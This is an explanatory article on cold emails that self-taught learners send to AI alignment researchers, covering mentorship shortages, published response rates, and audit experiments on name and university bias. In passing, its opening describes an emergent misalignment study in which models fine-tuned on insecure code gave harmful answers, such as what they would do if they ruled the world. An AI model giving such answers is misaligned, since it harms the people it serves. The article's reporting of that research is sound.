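# Cold emails from unaffiliated learners to alignment researchers

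## What is a cold email to an alignment researcher, and why do learners send one?

A cold email is an unsolicited email to someone the sender has never been in contact with. People who are teaching themselves AI alignment research send them to established researchers to ask a question, get an opinion on their work or find a mentor. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than today's. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model and test how it behaves, or analyze its internal computations to see how it reached an answer. A smaller part is mathematical theory.

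Someone might write because a replication failed. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a 2026 post by the blogger xplorer1, describes an attempt to repeat an experiment on "emergent misalignment". The original researchers had fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. xplorer1 used one of the same models and the paper's own settings, and trained with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model and adjusting only a small set of added weights. The model did not give the harmful answers and instead collapsed into producing code.

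Suppose a learner gets this result at home, with no supervisor and no colleague who has ever fine-tuned a model. The original effect may be more fragile than the paper suggested, the compression may have suppressed it, or the learner may have formatted the training text wrongly, which is easy to do and hard to notice. Another post on the same blog, xplorer1's *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, has "template bugs" in its full title. Someone who ran the original experiment might be able to tell in a few minutes which explanation is right. The learner can guess, post the result publicly and hope that the right person reads it, or write to one of the paper's authors.

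### Some terms

An *unaffiliated learner* is a person learning alignment research without a university, employer or programme in the field. The term includes a programmer at a bank who studies alignment in the evenings, but not a doctoral student in a machine learning group, even if nobody else in the group cares about alignment.

The *response rate* is the number of replies divided by the number of emails, and it depends heavily on which emails are counted. Say a learner sends 100 emails, 10 bounce, recipients open 45 of the rest, and 9 people reply. The response rate is 9% of emails sent, 10% of emails delivered, or 20% of emails opened. A polite refusal also counts as a reply, so a high response rate does not mean that many senders got what they wanted.

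An *audit experiment* is a field experiment in which researchers send near-identical messages from fictional senders and randomise one or more of the senders' traits, such as name or university. Real correspondence can't isolate the effect of a trait. If students at famous universities get more replies, it may be because they write better emails. When only the university differs, a large enough difference in replies must come from the university.

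A *signal* is something in an email that the recipient uses to judge the sender's ability or seriousness. Signals are most useful when a careless sender would find them hard to produce. For example, a link to working code that reproduces half of a paper's results is a stronger signal than calling the paper fascinating, because the code takes days to write. Recipients read signals quickly during *triage*, when they decide whether to answer an email, postpone it, redirect it or ignore it.

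### What the emails ask for

The *request* is what the sender asks the recipient to do, and requests vary enormously in how much work they involve. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, mentioned technical questions, advice and mentorship as things people might want when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in 2025. *Mentorship* here means repeated guidance on someone's research over weeks or months, as opposed to a single reply.

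The mentorship time in the table is based on a published figure. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, asked its spring 2026 mentors to commit 2 to 10 hours a week for three months. That is 26 to 130 hours over thirteen weeks, which a mentor can divide among several mentees. The other times in the table are illustrations, not measurements, and all the examples are about the learner with the failed replication.

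| Request | Example | Rough time for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A factual question about a paper | "Did you compute the training loss on the answers only, or on the prompts too?" | 1–5 minutes |
| A judgement on a project idea | "Would it be worth a month to test whether the effect survives in much smaller models?" | 10–30 minutes |
| Career advice | "Should I leave my job to do this full time?" | 15 minutes in writing, 30–45 on a call |
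| Comments on a draft | "Could you read my eight-page write-up before I post it?" | 1–3 hours |
| Mentorship or collaboration | "Would you supervise a follow-up project?" | 26–130 hours, going by SPAR's terms |

Even at the low end, mentoring takes about three hundred times as long as a slow answer to the factual question, so a response rate that combines all these requests is hard to interpret. A researcher who answers every question about her papers and turns down every request for mentorship could look generous or stingy, depending on which requests she receives.

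These requests differ in more than the time they take. Once the recipient has answered a factual question, the exchange can stop. To judge a project idea, she has to know what other groups are already doing, and if she carelessly says yes, the learner may lose a month. For example, two new papers had covered large parts of xplorer1's planned project before its first experiment had run. People inside a field sometimes hear about such work before it is public. Career advice depends on savings, family and temperament, and a short email from a stranger contains almost no information about these.

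Mentorship is the hardest request to agree to, because the recipient has to commit before she knows whether the person is any good. Mentorship programmes exist largely to reduce this risk. A SPAR mentor proposes a project, picks from a pool of applicants and may take nobody, while staff handle the administration and require regular written reports from the mentees. A stranger who asks for mentorship by email wants the same amount of time, but the recipient has no such support and no other candidates to compare.

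### Why there are too few mentors

In *AGI safety career advice* (May 2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that alignment is "mentorship-constrained." He advised people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. He suggested a professor's lab or an internship at an AI company, and he thought the best mentor might well be someone outside alignment, since most of the best researchers were not yet working on it. He acknowledged that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advised anyone trying it to pick research with fast feedback.

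The same post helps explain the demand. Ngo thought that a newcomer could start deep learning research with first-year undergraduate mathematics and decent coding skills, and he recommended replicating papers to learn. If he was right, a motivated programmer can produce a first result fairly soon. The supply of people who can tell whether that result is correct has not grown as quickly, because it takes years to train someone to do that well and the field was small a few years ago.

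More recent evidence suggests that the shortage has persisted. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers with research mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. It concluded that a major bottleneck for technical organisations was the scarcity of senior people able to supervise others. Money did not remove this bottleneck, because each senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Organisations responded by hiring people who needed hardly any supervision, which disadvantages those who still need it.

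These were impressions from interviews, as MATS itself pointed out, and an organisation that trains junior researchers has some interest in finding that training is scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a survey of the material published as of late April 2026, reached much the same view, but it relied heavily on those interviews, so it adds less independent support than it might seem to. It projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships in 2026, and reported that many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its author's own research, which was then unpublished.

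The best public data on demand for mentorship come from MATS, which published an analysis of five cohorts of applications in May 2026 (MATS, 2026). According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7%) received offers. The programme had about 100 mentors, so there were roughly 22 applicants and a little over one place per mentor.

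Demand has also grown, though unevenly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh, 1,454 for the eighth, 1,296 for the ninth and 2,210 for the tenth (summer 2026), though the last figure still includes a few duplicates. Some of the final increase came from MATS deliberately recruiting more people than usual at the first stage.

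The number of applications is an imperfect measure of the demand for mentors, because one person may apply to several programmes, and some applicants already have a doctorate or a job in the field and want the credential or the contacts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If mentors' hours were the only limit, those places would fill. The programmes probably also set a high standard, partly because weaker candidates would need more of the mentors' time.

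Sustained supervision by experienced people is scarce, but a researcher who cannot take on another mentee may still have five minutes for a stranger's question about her own paper. The shortage is a good reason to expect refusals at the bottom of the table above, but a much weaker reason to expect them at the top.

### Why learners write anyway

Most people who apply through the formal route are rejected. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg wrote in December 2026 that several months of applying for AI safety positions had so far been mostly unsuccessful. Rejection is common enough that *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026, included template letters for organisations to send.

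In the MATS process for summer 2026, only 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached review by mentors and their teams. Before that, a language model did the first screening, and language models graded the second stage against rubrics. A cold email goes straight to the researcher whose opinion the learner wants, although the researcher may delete it unread.

Programmes also run on fixed schedules. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that cohort would work from June through August, and applications typically open several months before a programme starts. This schedule doesn't much help someone who has one question about a replication that failed in September, and a single question doesn't require a fellowship.

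Learners also write because people in the field tell them to. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends emailing researchers about their papers and not taking it personally if they are too busy to respond. Ngo described a friend who had held jobs at four leading alignment organisations. None of those jobs existed until she contacted the organisation and suggested that it hire someone with her skills. She was offering something the organisations turned out to want, though, while most learners who write are asking for something.

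### What a student has that the learner lacks

A student's email comes from a university address, so the recipient can see that an institution selected the student and could identify them. An address from a free email provider doesn't show this, and the learner has to make up for it in the text.

A student can often get an introduction, too. If a supervisor knows the recipient, a two-line note from her turns the cold email into a warm one. In the MATS interviews, the strongest evidence about a job candidate was having worked with them directly or having an endorsement from a trusted colleague, which interviewees rated above credentials, interviews and even publications. This suggests that an introduction might help, though the comparison is loose because hiring is a much bigger decision than answering an email. The same interviewees gave little weight to generic academic references because,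 they said, every professor calls their students brilliant. An introduction from a professor the recipient has never heard of may therefore not help much.

The supervisor probably matters most, and she helps mainly before the student writes to anyone. She looks at the failed replication, asks whether he checked the formatting of the training data, and sends him to check it. This resolves most of his questions. By the time he sends one to the researchers who wrote the paper, he has already spent an hour on it with someone who knows how these experiments go wrong. An unaffiliated learner has usually had no such help, so whoever receives the question must first work out whether the whole problem is a bug.

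## How often do researchers answer emails from strangers?

Nobody seems to have published a response rate for cold emails to alignment researchers. No learner appears to have posted a log of such emails, and no known experiment has measured how often researchers answer unaffiliated learners. Two surveys of AI safety researchers got responses from 38% and 56% of recipients, but the senders belonged to the same small community as the recipients, and colleagues at several organisations passed on the first survey.

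Projects that emailed machine learning researchers in general had much lower response rates. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. The list included some LinkedIn connections and participants in Field's own AI safety fellowship, so not all of these emails were cold. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, offered to pay authors from NeurIPS and ICML, a similar conference, for an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% responded. The emails didn't mention AI safety, so dislike of the subject probably doesn't explain the low response rate.

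The closest thing to a sender's own record comes from Eugene Vinitsky, an AI researcher who wrote a guide to cold emailing. He says a 10% response rate "wouldn't be unusual". His own rate was about 10% earlier in his career and had risen to about 25% by the time he wrote the guide. He traces almost every good opportunity in his research career to a cold email, directly or indirectly, and mentions conversations, collaborations and the occasional internship offer. He gives no counts, so his rates are probably estimates from memory. Recipients may already have heard of him by the time his rate reached 25%, so the 10% figure is more relevant to a learner.

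### The figures side by side

Better data exist for academics in general. For *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues sent 34,000 emails from fictional PhD students to published academics. Some emails asked for a copy of a paywalled paper, and the others asked for the data behind a paper whose authors had promised in print to share it on request. In an older experiment, summarised in *Faculty in doctoral programs more responsive to white male prospective students* (2015), Katherine Milkman, Modupe Akinola and Dolly Chugh wrote to US professors as fictional prospective doctoral students, asking to talk briefly about the professor's work and about getting involved in it.

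Raff, who wrote *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), is the sender most like the learner with the failed replication. He was reimplementing machine learning papers without looking at the original code, and for 50 of them he emailed the authors with questions. He left out papers by colleagues and close friends, so most recipients were probably strangers. Unlike an unaffiliated learner, though, he had a company job and a university address. *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (2024) describes a similar effort in software engineering, in which researchers asked 40 authors for the materials behind their published studies.

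At the other extreme, *Undergraduates shouldn't need cold emails to land research at an R1 university* (Daily Bruin, November 2026) opens with a case in which over 100 emails to professors got no replies. The column ran in the student newspaper of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

Where the date of the emails is unknown, the table gives the year of publication.

| Sender | Recipient | Request | Year | Denominator | Rate |
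|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering researchers, in *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* | Authors in the same field | Study materials | 2024 | 40 authors approached | 75% |
| Fictional prospective doctoral students, from Milkman and colleagues | US professors | A brief meeting | 2015 | 6,548 emails sent | 67% within a week |
| Raff | Machine learning authors | Questions about their paper | 2012–2017 | 50 papers | 52% |
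| Vinitsky, once established | Researchers | Questions and project ideas | Undated | Emails sent, no count given | About 25% |
| Vinitsky, earlier | Researchers | Questions and project ideas | Undated | Emails sent, no count given | About 10% |
| Fictional PhD students, from Ibrahim and colleagues | Authors in many fields | The data behind a paper | 2025 | 16,000 sent; 6,981 opened | 11.3%; 26.0% |
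| Fictional PhD students, from Ibrahim and colleagues | Authors in many fields | A copy of a paper | 2025 | 18,000 sent; 9,850 opened | 10.4%; 19.0% |
| Field | Mostly NeurIPS authors | A survey | 2025 | 1,090 people emailed | 10% |
| Gates | NeurIPS and ICML authors | A paid interview | About 2022 | Emails sent, no count given | Usually under 5% |
| A student in the Daily Bruin column | UCLA professors | A place in a lab | 2026 | Over 100 emails sent | 0% |

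### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the spread in reply rates depends on which emails are counted. Of the 16,000 requests for data, 2,497 were never delivered. Researchers replied to 11.3% of emails sent, 13.4% of those delivered and 26.0% of those opened. An unopened email may have gone to a spam folder, or the recipient may have read only the subject line. A learner usually can't tell which happened, so the rate per email sent is the useful one for planning.

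Raff's 52% needs a larger correction because it is a rate per paper. He recorded a reply if any author answered, and recorded silence only after emailing every author whose address he could find. If each paper had three authors who each independently answered 22% of the time, about 52% of the papers would get a reply. His rate per email may therefore have been much closer to Vinitsky's than it looks in the table.

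Smaller requests don't necessarily get more replies. Attaching a PDF takes a minute, yet only about one in ten requests for one got a reply, while two thirds of professors answered a stranger who wanted a meeting. The professors worked in doctoral programmes, where a good applicant might spend years on their research. An author who sends a PDF gains a citation at best, and even that didn't seem to motivate recipients. Ibrahim and colleagues told some of them that the request was for a journal article and others that it was for a class project, and the difference had no detectable effect on replies.

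The size of the request seems to matter when recipients are similar and gain about equally little from replying. A 2022 survey of about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before got a 17% response rate, including partial responses. Gates asked 2021 authors from the same two conferences for most of an hour and got under 5%. The comparison is rough, because survey organisers can also do more than a learner can to get replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers lists payments, a pre-announcement and many reminders among its methods for raising the response rate.

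Response rates also differ by field, though not consistently. Authors in the physical sciences were 28.6% less likely than those in the health sciences to answer a request for a paper, but the gap for data requests was small and could have been chance. Rates also vary widely within a single discipline. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) cites a survey of authors at 56 computer systems conferences, where response rates ranged from 0% to 59% across conferences.

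The table isn't good evidence of a decline over time, because the requests and the senders changed along with the years, and the software engineers got their 75% fairly recently. Milkman and colleagues drew their universities from a 2010 ranking, Raff's attempts ended in 2017, and the UCLA column is from last month. UCLA professors do report getting a lot of email. One told the Daily Bruin that she gets about 80 messages a week about undergraduate research, and another that he used to get perhaps four a quarter and now gets four to seven a week.

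The UCLA case is also a single anecdote, and the column doesn't identify the sender or describe the emails. If each email had an independent 10% chance of a reply, 100 failures in a row would happen less than once in 30,000 tries. Even at 3%, it would happen only about once in 20. So this sender's true reply rate was probably very low. The most likely reason is that the emails weren't independent, because a template that puts off one professor will put off most of the others.

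### Replies that help

Most people who replied to Ibrahim and colleagues helped. Of the replies to paper requests, 88.9% supplied the paper, and 94.5% of replies to data requests were positive. These helpful replies made up 9.3% and 10.7% of emails sent, respectively. One author offered the data for $1,000 in cryptocurrency, but most who didn't want to help did not reply.

The gap between replying and helping widens when helping takes work. In the software engineering case, 30 of the 40 authors answered, but only 21 delivered the materials. Getting the materials typically took three emails. The first reply came after 24 days on average, and the materials about 29 days after that. The gap is probably wider still for mentorship requests. The 67% figure for professors counts responses of any kind, so it isn't the share who agreed to meet.

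A reply may help a great deal when someone is trying to reproduce a result. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may not fully explain the difference. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that authors who knew their results would hold up might have been more willing to help, and Raff suspected that getting a reply may have made him try harder. Whichever explanation is right, a learner who gets no reply has some reason to be less optimistic about the replication.

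### What happens as inboxes fill up

The best large-scale evidence on email load is more than a decade old. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, analysed 16 billion emails to and from about 2 million Yahoo Mail users. People replied to about 25% of their email on days when they received little, but to less than 5% on days when they received about 100 messages. They wrote more replies on busy days, but not nearly enough to keep up with the extra email.

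Much of a full inbox is advertising that nobody would answer, which could produce this pattern even if nobody were overloaded. Kooti and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only messages from people the user had exchanged email with, and the share answered still fell as the load grew. If people answer a smaller share of email from their own contacts when they are busy, a stranger is unlikely to do better. However, the study used Yahoo accounts, not researchers' work addresses, and didn't measure replies to strangers separately.

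The same study found that half of all replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. Those figures cover only pairs of people who had each replied to the other at least five times, so they are no guide to how long a learner should wait, and the software engineers' 24 days are a better guide.

Prominent researchers presumably get more email, and they seem to answer less of it. In a survey of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, the response rate was 21% among those senior enough for the conference to invite them to oversee reviewing, and close to 30% among everyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern with the h-index, a citation measure (an h-index of 40 means 40 papers with at least 40 citations each). Each extra point was associated with 0.8% lower odds of answering a request for a paper, or about a third lower odds over 50 points. For data requests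 the effect was less than half as large, and authors with longer careers were somewhat more likely to reply, which suggests that fame is more of an obstacle than age.

### What a learner can expect

Learners who email researchers short, specific questions about their own papers can reasonably expect replies to somewhere between 10% and 30% of their emails. The low end comes from Vinitsky's early career and from the requests for papers and data. The high end takes into account Raff's experience, adjusted down because he counted papers instead of emails and had affiliations.

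For requests for mentorship or a place on a project, under 5% is a better guess. This estimate is based mainly on Gates's paid interviews, and the UCLA anecdote weakly supports it. The 67% figure for professors is the main evidence against it, but those professors had a reason to want students, the emails asked only for a brief meeting, and the experiment is old.

These ranges are judgements, and the true rates could easily be two or three times higher or lower. Lacking an affiliation probably lowers the chance of a reply, but alignment is a small field where some people openly encourage newcomers to write, and that may help more than data from other fields would suggest. Learners can't reliably estimate the response rate from a few emails of their own, because even if the rate is 10%, about one in three people who send ten emails will get no reply.

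## Does the sender's name affect whether a professor answers?

The sender's name affected replies in 2010, at least for some requests. The best evidence is *What Happens Before?* (Milkman, Akinola and Chugh, 2015), the experiment with fictional doctoral applicants that produced the 67% response rate above. The researchers sent one email to each of 6,548 professors, varying only the sender's name and the day of the proposed meeting. Professors answered white men more often than everyone else when the meeting was a week away, but when it was the same day, the overall gap was small enough to be due to chance.

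### How the experiment worked

The researchers ran a small pilot in March 2010 and the main experiment that April. The professors came from 6,300 doctoral programmes at 259 US universities. Each sender claimed to be a prospective doctoral student who was very interested in the professor's research and planned to apply in the autumn. The sender asked for a ten-minute meeting while on campus, either that day or the following Monday. The email mentioned no specific research, so the same text could go to a chemist and a historian.

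To find names that clearly signalled race and gender, the researchers tested 90 names on 38 people with postgraduate degrees and kept the 20 identified most reliably. That gave two names for each gender in five groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Indian and Chinese. The white men were Brad Anderson and Steven Smith, and the other senders included Keisha Thomas, Juan Gonzalez, Raj Singh and Mei Chen. On average, people guessed the intended race 97% of the time and the intended gender 98%. Ling Wong was the weakest name, with only 78% identifying it as a woman's.

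Every email went out at about 8 a.m. local time on a Monday. The researchers recorded whether the professor replied within a week, how quickly, and whether they agreed to meet. They concentrated on replies because all of the bias arose at that stage. Professors who replied were no more likely to agree to meet white men than anyone else.

### Today or next week

The first analysis of these emails appeared in 2012. Professors answered 74% of the white men who asked to meet the following Monday and 64% of the other students. They agreed to meet 48% of the white men and 38% of the others. When students asked to meet the same day, professors answered 69% of the white men and 67% of the others, and agreed to meet 36% of the white men and 37% of the others.

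The table shows how each group's response rate compared with that of white men, in percentage points.

| Sender | Meeting today | Meeting next week |
|---|---|---|
| White women | +1 | −3 |
| Black women | +3 | −8 |
| Black men | −3 | −6 |
| Hispanic women | 0 | −1 |
| Hispanic men | 0 | −10 |
| Indian women | −2 | −11 |
| Indian men | −12 | −15 |
| Chinese women | −5 | −20 |
| Chinese men | −5 | −10 |

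Each figure comes from about 300 emails, so it has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. White women and Hispanic women may have faced no gap, but the gaps for Indian men and Chinese women are much harder to explain by chance. For requests to meet the same day, bias disappeared on average but probably not for every group, since Indian men did badly on those too.

With same-day requests, the gap closed largely because white men's reply rate fell from 74% to 69%, while everyone else's rose only from 64% to 67%. Women and minorities' chance of actually getting a meeting hardly changed, so these results don't give them a reason to ask for same-day meetings.

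### Why would a week matter?

The researchers' explanation comes from construal-level theory, which holds that people think about near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. A professor who is asked to meet today considers whether she has ten minutes free and where to meet. If the request is for next week, she considers whether the meeting is worth having. She knows almost nothing about the student, so she may fall back on stereotypes to decide.

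The researchers found some support for this theory in the replies. They rated a sample from 1 (about how to meet) to 3 (about why to meet). Replies about meeting the next week averaged 1.38, and replies about meeting the same day averaged 1.24. Professors were also more likely to ask for further credentials when the meeting was a week away. But the bias came from professors who didn't reply, so there were no emails from them to rate.

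A rival explanation is that professors were too busy to meet anyone at short notice, so bias couldn't show. This could explain part of the pattern in meetings, since professors agreed to fewer same-day meetings with white men, but it doesn't explain the pattern in replies. Professors answered about two thirds of same-day requests, so a gap in replies could easily have appeared.

Professors might also have found the same-day request rude and punished white men more for it. The researchers thought this unlikely because earlier studies had found that people judge women and minorities more harshly for breaking social norms, but that argument is indirect. Both versions of the email also apologised for the short notice, which is slightly odd in a request for a meeting a week away.

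A simpler possibility is that a request for next week is easier to put off. A professor may leave it in the inbox, return only to the senders who interest her, and forget the rest. The experiment can't separate this from the construal-level account, and the two may differ little in practice.

The timing effect is also much less certain than the 10-point gap for next week. That gap was about 8 points larger than the same-day gap, but the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points by a rough calculation.

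### Disciplines, pay and private universities

The 2015 paper reanalyses the same emails to find where the bias was worst, so it doesn't independently confirm the first experiment. An earlier working paper by Milkman, Akinola and Chugh, *Heterogeneity in Discrimination?*, gives the response rates by field, with both kinds of request combined. The salaries in the table below are national averages for nine months' work, from a 2004 survey, and the last column is the share of women among the professors in the experiment.

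| Field | White men answered | Others answered | Gap (points) | Average salary | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 81.3% | 62.3% | 19.0 | $63,651 | 26% |
| Education | 83.1% | 65.6% | 17.5 | $45,897 | 55% |
| Human services | 83.6% | 69.8% | 13.8 | $49,257 | 43% |
| Health sciences | 66.0% | 54.6% | 11.4 | $69,222 | 46% |
| Engineering and computer science | 68.1% | 59.0% | 9.1 | $71,107 | 15% |
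| Natural sciences and mathematics | 69.8% | 63.9% | 5.9 | $60,245 | 18% |
| Life sciences | 66.7% | 60.9% | 5.8 | $70,123 | 24% |
| Social sciences | 71.0% | 68.5% | 2.5 | $52,889 | 38% |
| Humanities | 76.0% | 75.5% | 0.5 | $46,375 | 38% |
| Fine arts | 58.3% | 74.8% | −16.5 | $38,023 | 38% |

The ranking is less reliable than the overall gap. Only 791 of the 6,548 emails were signed with white male names, so a small field such as fine arts, with 209 professors, probably received a few dozen of them. A response rate based on 30 emails has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Milkman and colleagues report much smaller errors for most fields, but their method treats all the emails under one name as a cluster. Such methods can understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and the study used only two white male names.

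Milkman and colleagues found a larger gap in better-paid disciplines. For next-week requests, each additional $10,000 in a discipline's average salary was associated with 16% lower odds of a reply to women and minorities, and with no detectable change for white men. They had expected a pattern like this because some psychological research links money to less generosity, and one economic theory holds that members of prestigious occupations fear that newcomers from other groups will lower that prestige. Milkman and colleagues also suggest that well-paid professors may value their time more and so be choosier about whom they help.

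This doesn't show that pay causes bias. The salaries are averages for a discipline, and nobody knows what the individual professors earned. Well-paid fields also differ from badly paid ones in status, links to industry and the people they attract. The pattern has exceptions too. Education paid little and had one of the largest gaps, while the life sciences paid well and had a fairly small one.

The gap was larger at private universities, which paid about $35,000 a year more on average. Their professors answered 77% of white men and 66% of women and minorities. At public universities the rates were 68% and 64%, a difference that could be chance. In these raw figures, the gap was larger at private universities because white men did better there, while women and minorities did no worse. With statistical controls, and for next-week requests only, Milkman and colleagues estimate that women and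 minorities had somewhat better odds at public universities. Neither a university's national ranking nor the professor's seniority made a detectable difference.

### More women and minorities did not mean less bias

Milkman and colleagues found no sign that fields with more women treat women better, though they had expected this. They looked at the shares of women and minorities among a discipline's professors, its doctoral students (by race only) and a university's undergraduates, and none of these predicted a smaller gap. In the table, education had the highest share of women and the second-largest gap. The only significant result was in the opposite direction to what they expected, with Hispanic students getting fewer replies at universities with more Hispanic undergraduates. With so many comparisons, that could easily be chance.

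Writing to a professor of the same gender or race didn't help much either. Women got no detectable benefit from writing to women, and Black, Hispanic and Indian students got none from writing to professors of their own group. Chinese students were the exception, as Chinese professors answered them more often than other professors did.

In the working paper, Milkman and colleagues point out that the share of Black professors ranged only from 0% to 4% across the broad fields, so these null results can't show what a large increase would do. The experiment also couldn't detect professors who seek out students from their own group, because it measured only how professors responded to students who wrote first.

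### What identical emails can and cannot show

The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names must have caused the gap. But the gap is an average, and each professor received only one email, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any particular professor is biased.

It also can't show why the professors behaved as they did. Some may have disliked certain groups, while others may have guessed, consciously or not, that a student with a certain name was less likely to be admitted or to do well, and the emails would look the same in either case.

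Milkman and colleagues acknowledge that a name may suggest class, birthplace or fluency in English as well as race and gender. They avoided anglicised names for the Chinese students so that the names would clearly signal race. A professor may therefore have assumed that Claire Smith was American but that Mei Chen was applying from China, and wondered about Mei Chen's visa or funding. If so, part of the gap for Chinese and Indian students reflects assumed nationality. That wouldn't make a missing reply any less harmful to a Chinese American student, but it would affect what might fix the problem. The experiment also doesn't show whether a Chinese student who signed as "Kevin" would have done better.

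Two names per group is a small sample. The researchers compared the two names within each group and found no significant difference in any of the ten pairs, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out modest differences.

The emails also contained unusually little information about the sender. They came from an unfamiliar domain and included nothing about the student's background, and a professor who searched for the sender would have found nothing. Earlier experiments on hiring and college admissions found more bias against Black candidates when their qualifications were ambiguous than when they were clearly strong or clearly weak. The gap might have been smaller if the students had described their work.

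### Is it acceptable to deceive professors?

The professors had not agreed to take part and believed they were writing to real students. US federal rules let an ethics board waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, researchers must also tell the subjects more about the study afterwards. The ethics boards of both universities that ran the experiment granted the waiver.

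The researchers tried to limit the burden on professors. When a professor accepted a meeting on the day of the launch, they sent a polite cancellation within ten minutes, and they cancelled later acceptances within two hours. Two weeks after the launch, they told every professor what the email had been for. Within two weeks of the study's end, they had deleted everything that could identify a participant.

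The case for the deception is strong, because asking for consent would have warned the professors and left a sample of those most willing to talk to students. But about 4,400 professors replied, and if each spent two or three minutes on it, they lost 150 to 220 hours in total. Some may also have rearranged their day. The deception could also harm real students, because professors who learn that a fictional student emailed them may be warier of the next stranger who writes.

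This burden would be greater in alignment research, where the same few people would receive the fake emails each time somebody ran an experiment. An experiment would also need about 330 emails per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between reply rates of 74% and 64%. If alignment researchers instead answered about 10% of white men and the gap were proportionally the same, they would answer about 8.6% of other senders. Detecting that gap would take around 7,000 emails per group, which is probably far more than the number of established researchers in the field.

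### Would alignment researchers behave the same way?

Some bias of this kind seems likely among alignment researchers. In engineering and computer science, the field in the experiment closest to alignment, professors answered 68% of white men and 59% of everyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues' much newer experiment reported racial bias in replies to requests for papers, so the problem isn't confined to 2010 or to doctoral applicants.

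The size of the gap is much harder to carry over to alignment researchers. Many of them work at companies and nonprofits, where they have no doctoral places to fill and no duty to encourage applicants. If they answer far fewer strangers than professors do, the gap in percentage points will probably be smaller, even if it is as large in proportion. The loose correlation between pay and bias across academic disciplines is a poor reason to think that researchers at AI companies, who are often very well paid, are more biased than professors. Alignment is also quite international, and a researcher who works with people from many countries may read less into a foreign name. No experiment has tested that, and the finding about representation is a reason not to count on it.

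A missed reply may do more harm to an unaffiliated learner, who has no supervisor to ask instead. Milkman told Knowledge at Wharton that the work drew partly on her own experience as one of few women among doctoral students in computer science. She said outsiders often need "insider information" to break into an industry. A learner who gets no reply also can't tell whether their name was a factor.

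As with the fictional students, the recipient often has only a name and a few sentences to judge a learner by. Milkman and colleagues suggest that people likely to face bias give more detail about themselves and make clear that they are genuine. For a learner, that could mean a link to code or to a web page with a real name on it. They didn't test this advice, and it puts the burden on people already at a disadvantage, but it takes little effort and would be sensible for any unknown sender.

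## Does the sender's institution affect the answer?

Naming a prestigious university in a cold email helps with some requests and makes no detectable difference to others. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when the sender has no university affiliation.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the two largest experiments on this question, varying the sender's university as well as the name. In both, the fictional students wrote from Gmail accounts and stated their country and university in the email, so recipients had only the sender's word for either.

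### Requests for a paper

Ibrahim and colleagues sent the 18,000 requests for papers between April and June 2025. The sender was Karl Wagner from Germany, Oluwasen Adeyemi from Nigeria or Faisal Malik from Pakistan. He claimed to study at New York University (in the world's top 50), Louisiana State University (ranked 501–600) or San Diego State University (ranked below 1,000), and he wanted the paper for either a journal article or a class project. Three names, three universities and two purposes make 18 versions of the email, and each version went to 1,000 authors. This factorial design lets researchers use every email in every comparison, so each university's rate comes from 6,000 emails spread evenly over the three names.

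The sender's university hardly affected the reply rate. By the counts in the supplement, authors answered 10.6% of the emails that named New York University, 10.9% of those that named Louisiana State and 9.7% of those that named San Diego State, and chance could explain the differences. The sender's name made more difference, with reply rates in the paper of 14.8% for Wagner, 11.4% for Adeyemi and 10.8% for Malik.

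Those three rates average about 12%, but all 1,878 replies make up only 10.4% of emails sent. The rates by sender must therefore use a smaller denominator, and they are consistent with using the roughly 15,200 emails that seem to have been delivered. The table shows each sender's rate with three denominators. The first and last columns of rates come from counts in the supplement, which differ from the paper's totals by a few emails.

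| Sender | Replies | Share of emails sent | Share of emails delivered | Share of emails opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Wagner | 764 | 12.7% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| Oluwasen Adeyemi | 520 | 8.7% | 11.4% | 18.3% |
| Faisal Malik | 589 | 9.8% | 10.8% | 16.5% |

Adeyemi does better than Malik on two of these bases and worse on the other. The rates imply that only about 4,560 of Adeyemi's 6,000 emails arrived, compared with about 5,160 of Wagner's and 5,450 of Malik's. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Each sender had a single Gmail account, so the cause may be technical, such as a spam filter that blocked one account more than the others. Wagner leads on every base, including opened emails, so differences in delivery don't fully explain his advantage.

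Authors at African universities favoured Adeyemi, with odds of answering him more than three times those of other authors. The experiment can't separate the effects of race and nationality, because each sender's name, photograph and stated country changed together.

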